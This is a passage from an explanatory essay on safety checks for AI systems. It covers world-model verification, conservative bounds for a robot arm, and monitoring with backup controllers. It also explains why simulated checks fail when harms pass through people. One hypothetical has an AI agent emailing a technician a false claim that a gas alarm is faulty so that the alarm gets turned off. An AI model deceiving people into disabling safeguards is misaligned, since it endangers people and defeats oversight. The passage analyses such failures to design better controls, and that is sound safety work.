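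The case for simulated checks is much stronger in narrow domains. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably work only in permitted locations. A synthesiser that blocks a list of dangerous sequences does not need a simulation of an epidemic, but it will not stop a pathogen missing from the list.

Conservative models are also practical over short periods. Suppose an arm needs half a second to stop and a person nearby can move at up to 1.6 m/s. The check can keep the arm's whole stopping path outside the area within 0.8 m of the person, without predicting where they will go. Over five seconds, the person could reach anywhere within 8 m, so the check would block almost every movement in an ordinary room. The arm therefore has to repeat the check many times a second and always be able to stop.

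Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong and switching to a backup if they appear. For example, a car cannot turn off its controller on a motorway, so the backup has to bring it to a safe stop.

Defenders can also reply that a partial check is better than none. In the earlier example, the 90% check cut the risk about ninefold. But this benefit can disappear if people trust the check so much that they switch to a less careful planner.

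### Harms that pass through people and institutions

Many harms that worry AI researchers depend on what people do. If an AI agent emailed a technician to say that a gas alarm was faulty, a physics simulator could predict how gas would spread through the building, but not whether the technician would believe the email and turn off the alarm. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a world model able to veto all potentially harmful outputs would have to forecast the human social world as well as the physical one.

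No equations predict human behaviour the way the laws of motion predict how a glass falls. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable. They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. That works for the person near the robot arm, because people can physically move only so fast. There is no similar limit on how people may respond to a message. If the set includes every possible response, almost any message could lead to harm and the check would block it. If the set is smaller, someone has to show that real people will stay within it.

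Paired tests are also harder to run when the outcome depends on people. A builder can drop 100 identical glasses but cannot repeat an election or a bank run under the same conditions. Unlike storms, people may change their behaviour when they learn of a prediction. LawZero's training method is meant to remove any reward for influencing people through predictions, but this does not make the predictions accurate.

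For these harms, limiting what an AI system may do is more dependable than simulating the consequences. An operator can withhold access to the alarm system, require a second person to confirm any shutdown, and let the agent act alone only when people can undo the result. Even a technically reversible action may have permanent effects. The network agent in *SENTINEL-RL* can restore a connection with one click, but if a hospital was using that connection during an emergency, restoring it will not undo any harm to a patient.
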